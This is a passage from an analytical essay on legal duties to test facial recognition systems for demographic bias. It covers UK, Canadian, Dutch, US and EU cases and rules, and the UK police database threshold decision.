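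One of his arguments relied on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Parliament introduced the duty in its modern form in 2000, after the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police. The duty made public bodies examine their own practices before anybody complained, whereas the older law dealt only with people who had committed an unlawful act.

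Bridges did not allege that NeoFace Watch was biased, and the lower court said this gave his argument "an air of unreality". It reasoned that when the police force began its trial of the software, the force neither knew nor ought to have known that the software might discriminate. This is close to the foreseeability test in negligence, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). The court held that requiring evidence of bias first would "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public bodies from accidentally overlooking such information. A body that lacks the relevant facts must take reasonable steps to get them.

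The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, which is why criminal courts warn juries about eyewitnesses. Checking individual matches also would not tell the force whether the software was biased.

It also relied on a review by one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. He found that 98.5% of the people in the false alerts and 98% of those in the true ones were white, and concluded that he had seen no bias. But the system deletes the faces of people who don't set off an alert, so nobody knew how many white and non-white people had passed the cameras, and nobody could calculate an error rate for either group. Edgell's figures are consistent with a higher rate of false alerts for either one. About 205 of the false alerts involved white people and 3 involved others.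 Suppose that 50,000 people had passed the cameras. If 1% of them were not white, the rate of false alerts was 0.6% for that group and about 0.4% for white people. If 5% were not white, their rate was 0.12%, and the rate for white people was still about 0.4%.

His figures on sex have a similar weakness. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, but these percentages depend partly on how many wanted women and wanted men happened to walk by.

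The force produced a statement from an NEC manager, which it had obtained only because Bridges had sued. The manager said that the company trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but he would not reveal the details because they were commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal accepted that this secrecy might be understandable but held that it did not help the force, which could not delegate its duty to a supplier.

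A tester can measure a system's error rates without knowing what was in its training data, although Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, thought the force needed that information to assess bias. The judges allowed for such testing when they criticised the force for never having sought "independent verification". Two years after the judgment, the National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace in this way with volunteers in London and Cardiff.

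The Court of Appeal concluded that the force had not done all it reasonably could. It did not say how large or how recent a test needed to be. The section 149 duty is about process, so a force that measures a gap and considers it seriously can still use the system without breaching the duty. Bridges also won on two other grounds, one of which was that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. He received only a declaration that the force had broken the law, which both sides had agreed was sufficient. The Equality Act does not allow damages for a breach of this duty.

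### Risk scores in Canadian prisons

Two years before *Bridges*, Canada's highest court decided a similar case about psychological tests. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences and had spent over 30 years in federal custody. The prison service used five tools to assess whether prisoners were psychopathic or likely to reoffend. Researchers had developed and tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous people.

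The Correctional Service of Canada is required by statute to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of nine Supreme Court judges held that the service had breached this duty in its use of risk-assessment tools on Indigenous offenders. The service had long known of concerns that the tools were culturally biased, but it kept using them without doing the research that could feasibly have settled the matter. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, observed that the tools were considered useful because scientists can validate them. He added that a bad test could also endanger the public if it underestimated the risk an offender posed.

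All nine judges rejected Ewert's further argument that the service had violated his rights under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution. To show that the tools interfered arbitrarily with his liberty, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's aims. A tool can be noticeably less accurate for one group and still have some connection to public safety, which was one of those aims. His equality claim failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

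Nobody had studied how the tools performed on people like him. That was enough to prove a breach of the statute, but his other claim failed because nobody could say whether the tools had harmed him. A developer's failure to test a face recognition system can likewise prove a breach while leaving the claimant unable to prove harm, unless the claimant's own expert can run the test.

The two dissenting judges thought that "information" in the statute meant facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record. On their reading, the service only had to record the test scores correctly, even if the scores meant little. They also objected to the declaration because they thought it would let prisoners bypass the usual way of challenging official decisions. The declaration did not change any decision about Ewert. He would still have to ask a court to review each one, as the Supreme Court of Canada notes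 in its brief on the case.

*Ewert* demands less of public bodies than *Bridges* does. The Canadian prison service had ignored specific warnings for years, so a finding of negligence would have been easy. South Wales Police lost without anyone having to show that the force had been warned. The judges could have found warnings if they had asked about them, because Klare and colleagues had published results on three commercial products five years before the force's trial of the technology began.

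### A complaint about exam software

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, had to sit exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that checks through a webcam that a student's face is present. Pocornie said that it repeatedly failed to find her face, and that she could take her exams only with a lamp shining on it. Proctorio was only detecting faces, so this was a failure at the step that comes before matching in facial recognition.

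She complained in 2022 to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding rulings on equal treatment. That December it decided that her experience, together with research showing that such software often works less well on dark skin, was enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the university had to prove that the software had not disadvantaged her. This shift in the burden of proof comes from European equality law and greatly helps people who cannot inspect the software.

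In October 2023 the Institute ruled that the university had met its burden of proof. The university's analysis of her exam log files did not show that she had more trouble than other students. But the Institute also found that the university had handled her complaint carelessly.

The logs seem rather weak evidence of how the program treats other students, because they covered one person and could not establish how often it failed on dark skin in general. A student who has found that a lamp solves the problem may also leave ordinary logs, because the program works while the lamp is on. A test on volunteers with different skin tones, in ordinary room lighting, would have been much more informative. South Wales Police lost because it had never sought such evidence. The university could win without it because it only had to show that the software had not disadvantaged Pocornie herself.

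### Shaun Thompson and the Metropolitan Police

On 23 February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on live facial recognition.

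The High Court dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* on 21 April 2026. The claimants had argued that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy breached the European Convention on Human Rights by giving officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. Two judges rejected this argument. The policy, which dates from September 2024, allows the cameras only in three situations, such as at a crime hotspot, and has detailed rules on watchlists and on who must approve each operation.

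"Foreseeability" was central to the judgment, but in a different sense from the one in negligence. The Convention requires published rules that let people foresee how officials may use their powers. The parties did not dispute whether a careful police force would have foreseen false matches, and the court did not consider how accurate the software was or whether using it was proportionate.

The claimants brought no challenge under the equality duty. They suggested that the police might send the cameras disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live, but this did not persuade the court that the policy was unlawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity because the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. Under the policy, senior officers "should consider" the effect on protected groups, but Page doubts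 that this would prevent a racially discriminatory choice of location.

Thompson's case might not have been the best one for testing the software's accuracy on dark skin, because brothers often look alike and a system that confused them may be no less accurate on dark skin than on light. He intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* asks supporters to help pay for the appeal. Until a higher court rules, the decision does not change the duty to check for bias set out in *Bridges*.

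### Rite Aid

American police forces have no general duty like section 149, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies. In December 2023 the FTC settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The company told staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they collected tens of thousands of pictures, many of them blurred or badly lit. Customers did not know about the system.

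The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid had never tested the software's accuracy and had not asked its first supplier for test results, although the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid did not measure the rate of false alerts during the pilot, and it again asked for no evidence when it changed suppliers. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

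Some of the faults were obvious without a formal test. One picture led to more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Another, from a shop in the Bronx, led to over 1,000 alerts in about two months, almost all around Los Angeles. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

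Rite Aid had also never checked whether error rates differed by race or sex. The FTC had no such rates either, so it used indirect evidence. Alerts with low similarity scores are more often wrong, and they were significantly more common at shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. This is suggestive, but poorer cameras in those shops could have had the same effect. Better evidence would have required records of whether alerts were correct, but Rite Aid's staff, who were supposed to note the outcome of every alert, failed to do so for about two-thirds of them.

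Rite Aid's choice of shops made matters worse. Areas where white people were not the largest group had about 20% of its shops but about 60% of those with face recognition. A shop in these areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as a shop elsewhere ((0.6/0.2) ÷ (0.4/0.8) = 6). Even software with equal error rates would have produced far more false alerts per resident in these areas.

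The legal test was whether the practice was unfair, which means that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. This resembles Learned Hand's comparison of burden and risk, except that the FTC can act before anybody is hurt. The test does not depend on intent, but the complaint describes the risks as "reasonably foreseeable" because Rite Aid had told staff to act on alerts, including by calling the police, and soon learned that many alerts were false.

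The FTC announced that the settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses a similar system, it must test it, tell people when it adds them to a database, and stop if it cannot control the risks. The shoppers received no compensation. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, and because it settled, no judge decided whether failing to test was unfair. The case is therefore much better evidence of what the FTC expected in 2023 than of what a court would require.

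### IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias

A year later the FTC acted against IntelliVision, a Californian developer of face recognition software for products such as home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024 the company advertised "[z]ero gender or racial bias" on its website and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. It had no tests to support the claim about bias. NIST had tested the company's algorithms at various points from 2019 to 2023, and the published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

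This time the FTC charged IntelliVision with deception, so it had to show only that the company had made a claim it could not support, not that the software had locked a customer out or let a burglar in. Under the final order, which all five commissioners approved, IntelliVision may not advertise its software as accurate or unbiased unless it has "competent and reliable testing".

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with the settlement but refused to say that software must have equal error rates to be unbiased. He wrote that the meaning of "bias" is "open to philosophical and political dispute", and that it might instead depend on the developers' intentions or on how diligently they tried to avoid disparities. These three possible meanings roughly match the three competing views of responsibility. Ferguson did not need to choose among them,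 because a company that uses an ambiguous word must be able to support every meaning a reasonable customer might give it. A reasonable customer might have expected equal error rates, which IntelliVision's software did not have.

This approach affects only companies that make claims about their products, so a developer that has never tested its product can comply by deleting a sentence from its website. The order is most useful when buyers insist on a written assurance about bias, because the developer then has to test the product, lie or lose the sale.

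### Rules that require testing in advance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 directly requires developers to check their systems. This duty covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most software for identifying people at a distance. Verification software is not in that category, so the duty would not usually apply to a passport gate.

Article 10 requires the photographs that a developer uses for training and testing to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom customers will use the system. The developer must examine the photographs for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data. If nine-tenths of the faces in its test collection were white, a developer would have trouble showing that it had done this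 for a system meant for a city like Paris.

The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where they need it to find and correct bias, which removes one excuse for not testing. Other articles require developers to declare their system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs on particular groups. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A person whom the software misidentifies can complain to a regulator, but the Act itself gives them no right to compensation.

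These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Article 10 therefore does not yet bind anyone who sells face recognition to the police. When it does, it will not set a maximum difference between groups. It requires an examination and "appropriate" measures, so a developer could comply and still be left with a difference it was unable to remove.

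Colorado came closest to writing a foreseeability rule for discrimination into American law. A 2024 statute would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Deployers would also have had to assess each system's impact every year. The definition of discrimination covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a breach of the duty of care would have been much like Oppenheimer's negligent discrimination. The definition excluded tests that a company ran only to find or reduce discrimination, which partly addressed the worry that looking for a gap creates liability.

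Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and it covered decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, so it would probably not have applied to a police search for a burglar. It never took effect. Lawmakers first moved its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care. It mainly requires telling people that an automated system influenced an important decision about them, and letting them correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

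Telling people that software rejected them is a poor substitute for testing it when the problem is a difference in error rates. A person who is told this can contest the decision, but she cannot tell from one rejection whether the software rejects people like her more often. Pocornie lost her complaint even though she knew which program it concerned.

The British government, by contrast, promised a law requiring such tests in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. Police could use the technology only if it had undergone rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would set standards and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using a system. Separate codes of practice would cover the police and private companies, including shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework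 for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes these as high-level proposals, so the details may change before Parliament votes on them.

The proposal would improve on *Bridges* because forces would know before buying a system that it needed independent testing, and a watchdog could act without waiting for a campaigner to sue. How much it would help depends largely on what counts as passing, which the announcement does not specify. The announcement describes the government's new search algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". If this is the Idemia product that the National Physical Laboratory tested, the description is true only within a range of thresholds. An American company that advertised its product in those words would probably fail Ferguson's test.

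### The duties compared

| Law and example | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Must harm be shown? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK equality duty (*Bridges*) | Public bodies | Using a system without reasonable steps to find out about bias; no warning needed | No | Declaration, no damages |
| Canadian prison statute (*Ewert*) | Federal prison service | Not taking all reasonable steps to ensure accuracy; here, after known concerns | No | Declaration |
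| Canadian Charter (*Ewert*) | Government | Arbitrary or unequal effects | Yes; the claim failed | None |
| Dutch equal treatment law (Pocornie) | The university | Outcome, unless justified | A disadvantage, though the burden of proof can shift; the claim failed | Non-binding ruling |
| European human rights law (*Thompson*) | Police | Rules too vague to prevent arbitrary use | An interference with rights, which the police accepted; the claim failed | None |
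| US unfair practices (Rite Aid) | Companies | Likely injury that outweighs the benefits; the FTC also called it foreseeable | No, likely injury is enough | Ban, deletion, safeguards |
| US deceptive practices (IntelliVision) | Companies that make claims | A claim without adequate tests behind it | No | Ban on unsupported claims |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers | Not examining data for bias or not acting on it | No | Fines, from December 2027 |
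| Colorado's 2024 statute | Developers and deployers | Lack of care against known or foreseeable discrimination | No | Civil penalties; replaced before it took effect |
| UK proposals of 2026 | Police forces | Using technology without independent bias tests | No | Injunction in extreme cases |

Most of these rules do little for a person who is falsely matched. Where the only legal question is whether somebody checked, a claimant can win without proving bias but seldom receives any money. To be compensated, someone like Choudhury has to bring another claim, such as false imprisonment or indirect discrimination. Proof that nobody tested the software may help him with that claim, since a police force can hardly justify relying on a system whose errors it never measured.

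Weak remedies can also reduce how much testing gets done. A declaration against a police force leaves it with legal fees and some embarrassment, and few people can afford to bring a case that pays no damages. Rite Aid lost the use of its system for five years, which a company would find much harder to treat as a business expense. An injunction under the British proposals could have a similar effect if the watchdog is willing to seek one before somebody is wrongly arrested.

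The decisions also barely address test results. A force could commission an excellent test, learn that its system wrongly flags Black women many times as often as white men, and have done all the investigation that *Bridges* requires, though it could no longer claim to be unaware of the disparity.

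## When the gap is known and the system stays in use

British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the face search in the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They ordered a stricter threshold, then withdrew the order a month later. A later search of the same database led officers to Alvi Choudhury.

### What officials knew, and when

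The database went live in 2011 so that police forces could share intelligence. It gained a face search in 2013, which was upgraded in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the independent test. Forces now run about 25,000 searches a month. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released the current version of the software in 2020 and has updated it several times since.

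The Home Office ran its own tests in 2022. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the upgraded system returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. But it produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the system independently, while working to increase the number of searches significantly.

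The Home Office received draft results in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the policing minister. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision in October. Ministers first heard about the bias that same month.

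The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. That spring the police inspectorate was urging forces to "fully exploit" such searches and to check the images from every investigation against the databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. By then forces had run roughly 300,000 searches since the council's reversal.

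The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory reused photographs of the 401 volunteers from its test of NEC's software. Some of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and others from the police cadets. The pictures were custody-style portraits, phone pictures like those officers take, snapshots and selfies. The gallery was again balanced by ethnicity and sex.

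The gallery included the volunteer's portrait in 3,513 searches. With no threshold, the software ranked that portrait first in all but three of them. In the other 3,914 searches, the gallery had no portrait of the volunteer.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
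| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Most public discussion has concerned the results at a threshold of 0.80, where the false positive rate for Black people was about 137 times the rate for white people. At 0.70 it was only 4.4 times as high, but the gap between the two rates was larger, at 39 false positives per 100 searches compared with about 5 at 0.80.

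The Home Office and the chiefs' council have refused to disclose the threshold that police use. But the Home Office has said that, at the setting police use, the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The laboratory's tests produced hit rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. If the Home Office was relying on those tests, police have been using a setting at which the gap between groups is large.

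At a threshold of 0.85, the system's hit rates for Black and white people were almost identical (96.8% and 96.9%), and the remaining difference in false positives was not statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the hit rates diverged, to 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. Raising the threshold therefore protects innocent Black people from false matches but also leaves more guilty Black people unidentified.

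It would be a mistake to apply these settings directly to the national database. It holds about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test gallery, so a threshold that looks safe in the test may not be safe there. If the formula for searches given earlier holds for this software and the mix of faces is the same, a false positive rate of 5.5% in the test would become more than 99% in the database, and 0.04% would become about 4%. Even at a threshold of 0.85, nearly half of the searches for Black people who are not in the database would return somebody. The database probably has a smaller proportion of Black faces than the test gallery, which would lower the figures for Black people and raise those for white people.

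These errors put people in the gallery at risk, not the suspect on camera. The laboratory calculated who would come top of the list if the people in the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people whom police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black and Asian people would make up about 56% of the wrong top candidates, but they made up about 18% of the arrests used in the calculation. The evenly balanced test gallery exaggerates this difference because it contains more Black and Asian faces than a typical police gallery.

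Many of the people in the real gallery have never been convicted of anything. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that it includes large numbers of people who were arrested but never charged. Choudhury was one of them.

### What the higher threshold cost

According to the council's documents, raising the threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from about 14,000 to 3,500. They also say the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and that forces complained of "results of limited benefit".

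The published figures don't show how many of the 10,500 lost leads pointed to the right person, because a search counts as returning a possible match whether or not the match is correct. Losing those leads would be a serious loss if most were right, but if most were wrong, the higher threshold mainly saved officers from wasting time on innocent people.

Let *m* be the share of searches in which the culprit's photograph is in the database, *h* the share of those in which the system finds him, and *f* the false positive rate when he is absent. The share of searches that return someone is then roughly

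m × h + (1 − m) × f

Nobody has published *m*, and *h* and *f* depend on how clear the pictures are. Two hypothetical cases that both fit the fall from 56% to 14% show how much these values matter. For simplicity, both assume that the higher threshold produced no false positives.

| | Clear photographs | Poor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate before the change | 99.8% | 90% |
| Hit rate after the change | 91.9% | 30% |
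| Culprit is in the database | 15% of searches | 47% of searches |
| True leads lost each month | About 300 | About 7,000 |
| False leads avoided each month | About 10,200 | About 3,500 |

About 97% of the lost leads were worthless when the photographs were clear. But when the photographs were poor, two-thirds of the lost leads were correct, and the police forces had good reason to complain. This second case is plausible because images from security cameras are often poor.

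The police could have found out which case was closer to the truth by running every search at both thresholds for a few weeks, following up the extra candidates and recording how many were the right person. Without such records, the chiefs were weighing a known increase in bias against a benefit whose size they did not know.

### The official defence and its critics

The Home Office's main defence is that software never decides whom to arrest. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office acknowledges the bias only "in a limited set of circumstances", and adds that police have reissued guidance and training to remind users of these safeguards. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The Home Office had also bought a replacement that the laboratory found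 could run without significant differences between groups.

The searches are also useful. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone typically took minutes with the software and around fourteen days without it. It gives the example of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used face recognition on security footage and arrested him within 48 hours. A threshold that missed men like him would also harm people, including dark-skinned women.

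Human review reduces the number of people who come under suspicion, but not necessarily the inequality between groups. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false candidates from every group. In 10,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80, the number of Black people wrongly put forward falls from 550 to about 28, and the number of white people from 4 to 0.2. The ratio is still about 137 to 1. If a mostly white team of reviewers finds it harder to tell Black strangers apart, as research on the cross-race effect suggests it might, the ratio will increase. The reviewers' task is also difficult because the software gives them the faces most like the culprit's from 19 million photographs.

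The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the system has caused no harm. A person who spends a night in custody may never learn that software suggested his name, and the police force may not recognise that a software error led to the arrest. Counting wrongful arrests also leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), four officials who oversee police forces accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". They complained that people had known about the failures for some time without telling the communities affected.

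Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. The test results suggest that users don't have to accept it when the photographs are clear, since the software found over 97% of people at a threshold of 0.85. When the photographs are poor, this product may be useful only if they do.

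The Home Office deserves some credit for commissioning the test, which many buyers never do. But it could easily have told the regulator in March 2024, without waiting for a new algorithm.

### Later arrests, an inspection and the replacement

Reports of wrongful arrests soon appeared. In March 2026 the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary about allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after false matches. The letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), cites a report of Choudhury's arrest, which took place the month after the Home Office published the test. The chair asked how the Home Office tracks such arrests and how many there have been.

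His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, published its findings on these searches in November 2026. The government had asked it to examine, among other things, whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarizes the findings in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

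That is well above the 56% in the council's documents and more than five times the 14% under the stricter threshold. The two sources may count matches differently, but the comparison does not suggest that police had returned to a cautious setting.

The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. This weakens the official defence considerably, because the Home Office depended on those checks to protect people from the bias. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which left people in the gallery who should not have been at risk. They did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Missing records also make it harder to count wrongful arrests and correct leads.

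The Home Office planned to introduce the replacement in 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of ministerial answers, reports a £26 million investment in the new national system and says police would test it in the coming months. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still asking whether forces outside the pilot were using the old algorithm.

The committee also wanted to know whether police would have to keep the new software at settings without significant bias. Such a requirement may matter more than the purchase itself, because the laboratory's finding about the replacement applies only to a range of thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness between groups against "the operational imperative to find true matches". If forces again complained about too few leads, a chief constable could lower the new system's threshold, as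 the council did with the old one.

### The passport photo checker and the Essex pause

The Home Office had accepted a known gap before. Its online passport service checks whether an applicant's photograph meets the rules, such as having the eyes open. In October 2019 *New Scientist* reported on documents, obtained by the campaign group medConfidential, showing that officials knew before launching the checker that people with very light or very dark skin had trouble getting a photograph accepted. The officials launched it anyway because they judged its overall performance good enough. When the BBC tested the checker in 2020 with photographs of politicians, it rated 22% of the pictures of dark-skinned women as poor quality, compared with 14% for light-skinned women and 9% for light-skinned men.

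The passport photo checker does not compare faces, and applicants could override a rejection and submit the photograph anyway, so the harm was mostly irritation and some indignity. Launching a system with a known gap is easier to defend when the person affected can correct the error at once. Someone in a police gallery can't do that, because he doesn't know a search has taken place. Officials may reasonably use overall performance to decide whether a passport website is worth having, but overall performance is a poor guide to whether the website's errors are fair.

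Like South Wales Police, Essex Police used live face recognition, but it reacted very differently to much weaker evidence. Of the two academic studies it had commissioned, one indicated a possible bias in how often the system recognised people on the watchlist, and the other found no statistically relevant bias. The force paused deployments because of the possible bias, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Its last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, and by March 2026 it had revised its policies and procedures and was ready to resume. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had paused before the regulator's audit.

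The possible bias in Essex was also of a different kind, because it mainly affected wanted people. In an experiment with paid actors, University of Cambridge researchers found that the system correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, and that it was more likely to identify men and Black participants than women and participants from other ethnic groups. False identifications were extremely rare. A wanted Black man was therefore more likely to be caught than a wanted white woman, which can still be unfair but does not lead to innocent people being detained.

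Essex, which had used the cameras 77 times in all, lost less by pausing than the country's police forces would have lost by giving up searches of the national database. But the chiefs' council could have continued the searches with a higher threshold, a measure it had already tried and dropped after a month.

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published a test of Apollo 4, live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, the system recognised 89% of those on it and wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 of the others. With a watchlist a tenth of that size, it wrongly flagged about 1 in 57,000, as the formula for small galleries predicts. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports that differences between demographic groups were not statistically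 significant at thresholds of 55 and 63. It does not make this claim for a threshold of 50, the lowest of the three the laboratory considered.

Essex uses Corsight's software and has put this test on its website, but the test does not show that the pause was unnecessary. The official summary does not mention Essex, and the force has not said publicly which version it was running before the pause. It had asked the supplier to review the results and try to update the software, so Apollo 4 may be a newer version than the one that caused concern. The hit rates also differ greatly, at 89% in the laboratory's test and 50.7% in the Cambridge experiment, which is another reason not to treat the two as tests of the same system in the same conditions.

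Essex had made this mistake before. Biometric Update reports that Essex promised fair results at a threshold of "0.6 or above" in its earlier impact assessment, a figure from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Essex did not use that software, so the figure was irrelevant to its system.

### What knowledge changes

Before 2022 the obvious complaint against the Home Office was that it had been negligent in not checking a product from an industry with a published record of performance gaps. After its own tests in 2022 and the laboratory's draft in March 2024, it could no longer claim ignorance. Officials then had to decide what to do about the gap, and a court would ask whether they responded reasonably.

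English criminal law has a useful definition of recklessness, although nobody has suggested prosecuting the police chiefs. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because they had not realised that the fire might spread. It held that a person is reckless if he takes a risk he is aware of when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about.

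The chiefs knew of the risk, since their council's own documents discuss the bias and how far the higher threshold reduced it. The dispute is about whether it was reasonable to take that risk. In the chiefs' favour, the searches help to catch dangerous people, trained staff check the results, and a replacement was on the way. A chief who believed that most of the lost leads were correct could honestly think that the lower threshold would spare more people from harm.

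But the chiefs had not established that most of the lost leads were correct, and they had other options. They could have kept the lower threshold for murders and rapes and used the higher one for lesser crimes, such as the £3,000 burglary that led to Choudhury's arrest. They could have tried a setting in between, or required a second, independent comparison of any candidate who appeared only because of the lower threshold. Returning to the old setting looks reckless unless they considered such options and had good reasons to reject them.

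The degree of fault also depends on the harm. With 25,000 searches a month, it was practically certain that innocent people would appear as possible matches and that Black and Asian people would be overrepresented among them. The chiefs therefore acted with knowledge of that harm. An arrest was less certain, because it also depended on officers neglecting the checks required under their guidance. Recklessness more accurately describes the chiefs' fault for arrests, and the case for it became stronger after December 2025, when the results were public and forces had been told to take extra care.

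The false matches were neither the chiefs' aim nor a means to it, so neither *Feeney* nor the doctrine of double effect would treat them as intended. Knowledge can come close to intent, however. In *R v Woollin* (1998), where a man had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface, the House of Lords held that a jury may find intent if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. Someone might argue by analogy that the chiefs intended the false matches, but that would be an odd description of people who would have welcomed a system that produced only true leads. It is less clear whether they were indifferent. If the extra false matches had fallen mainly on white people, the forces might have complained less about the stricter threshold, though no evidence shows this either way.

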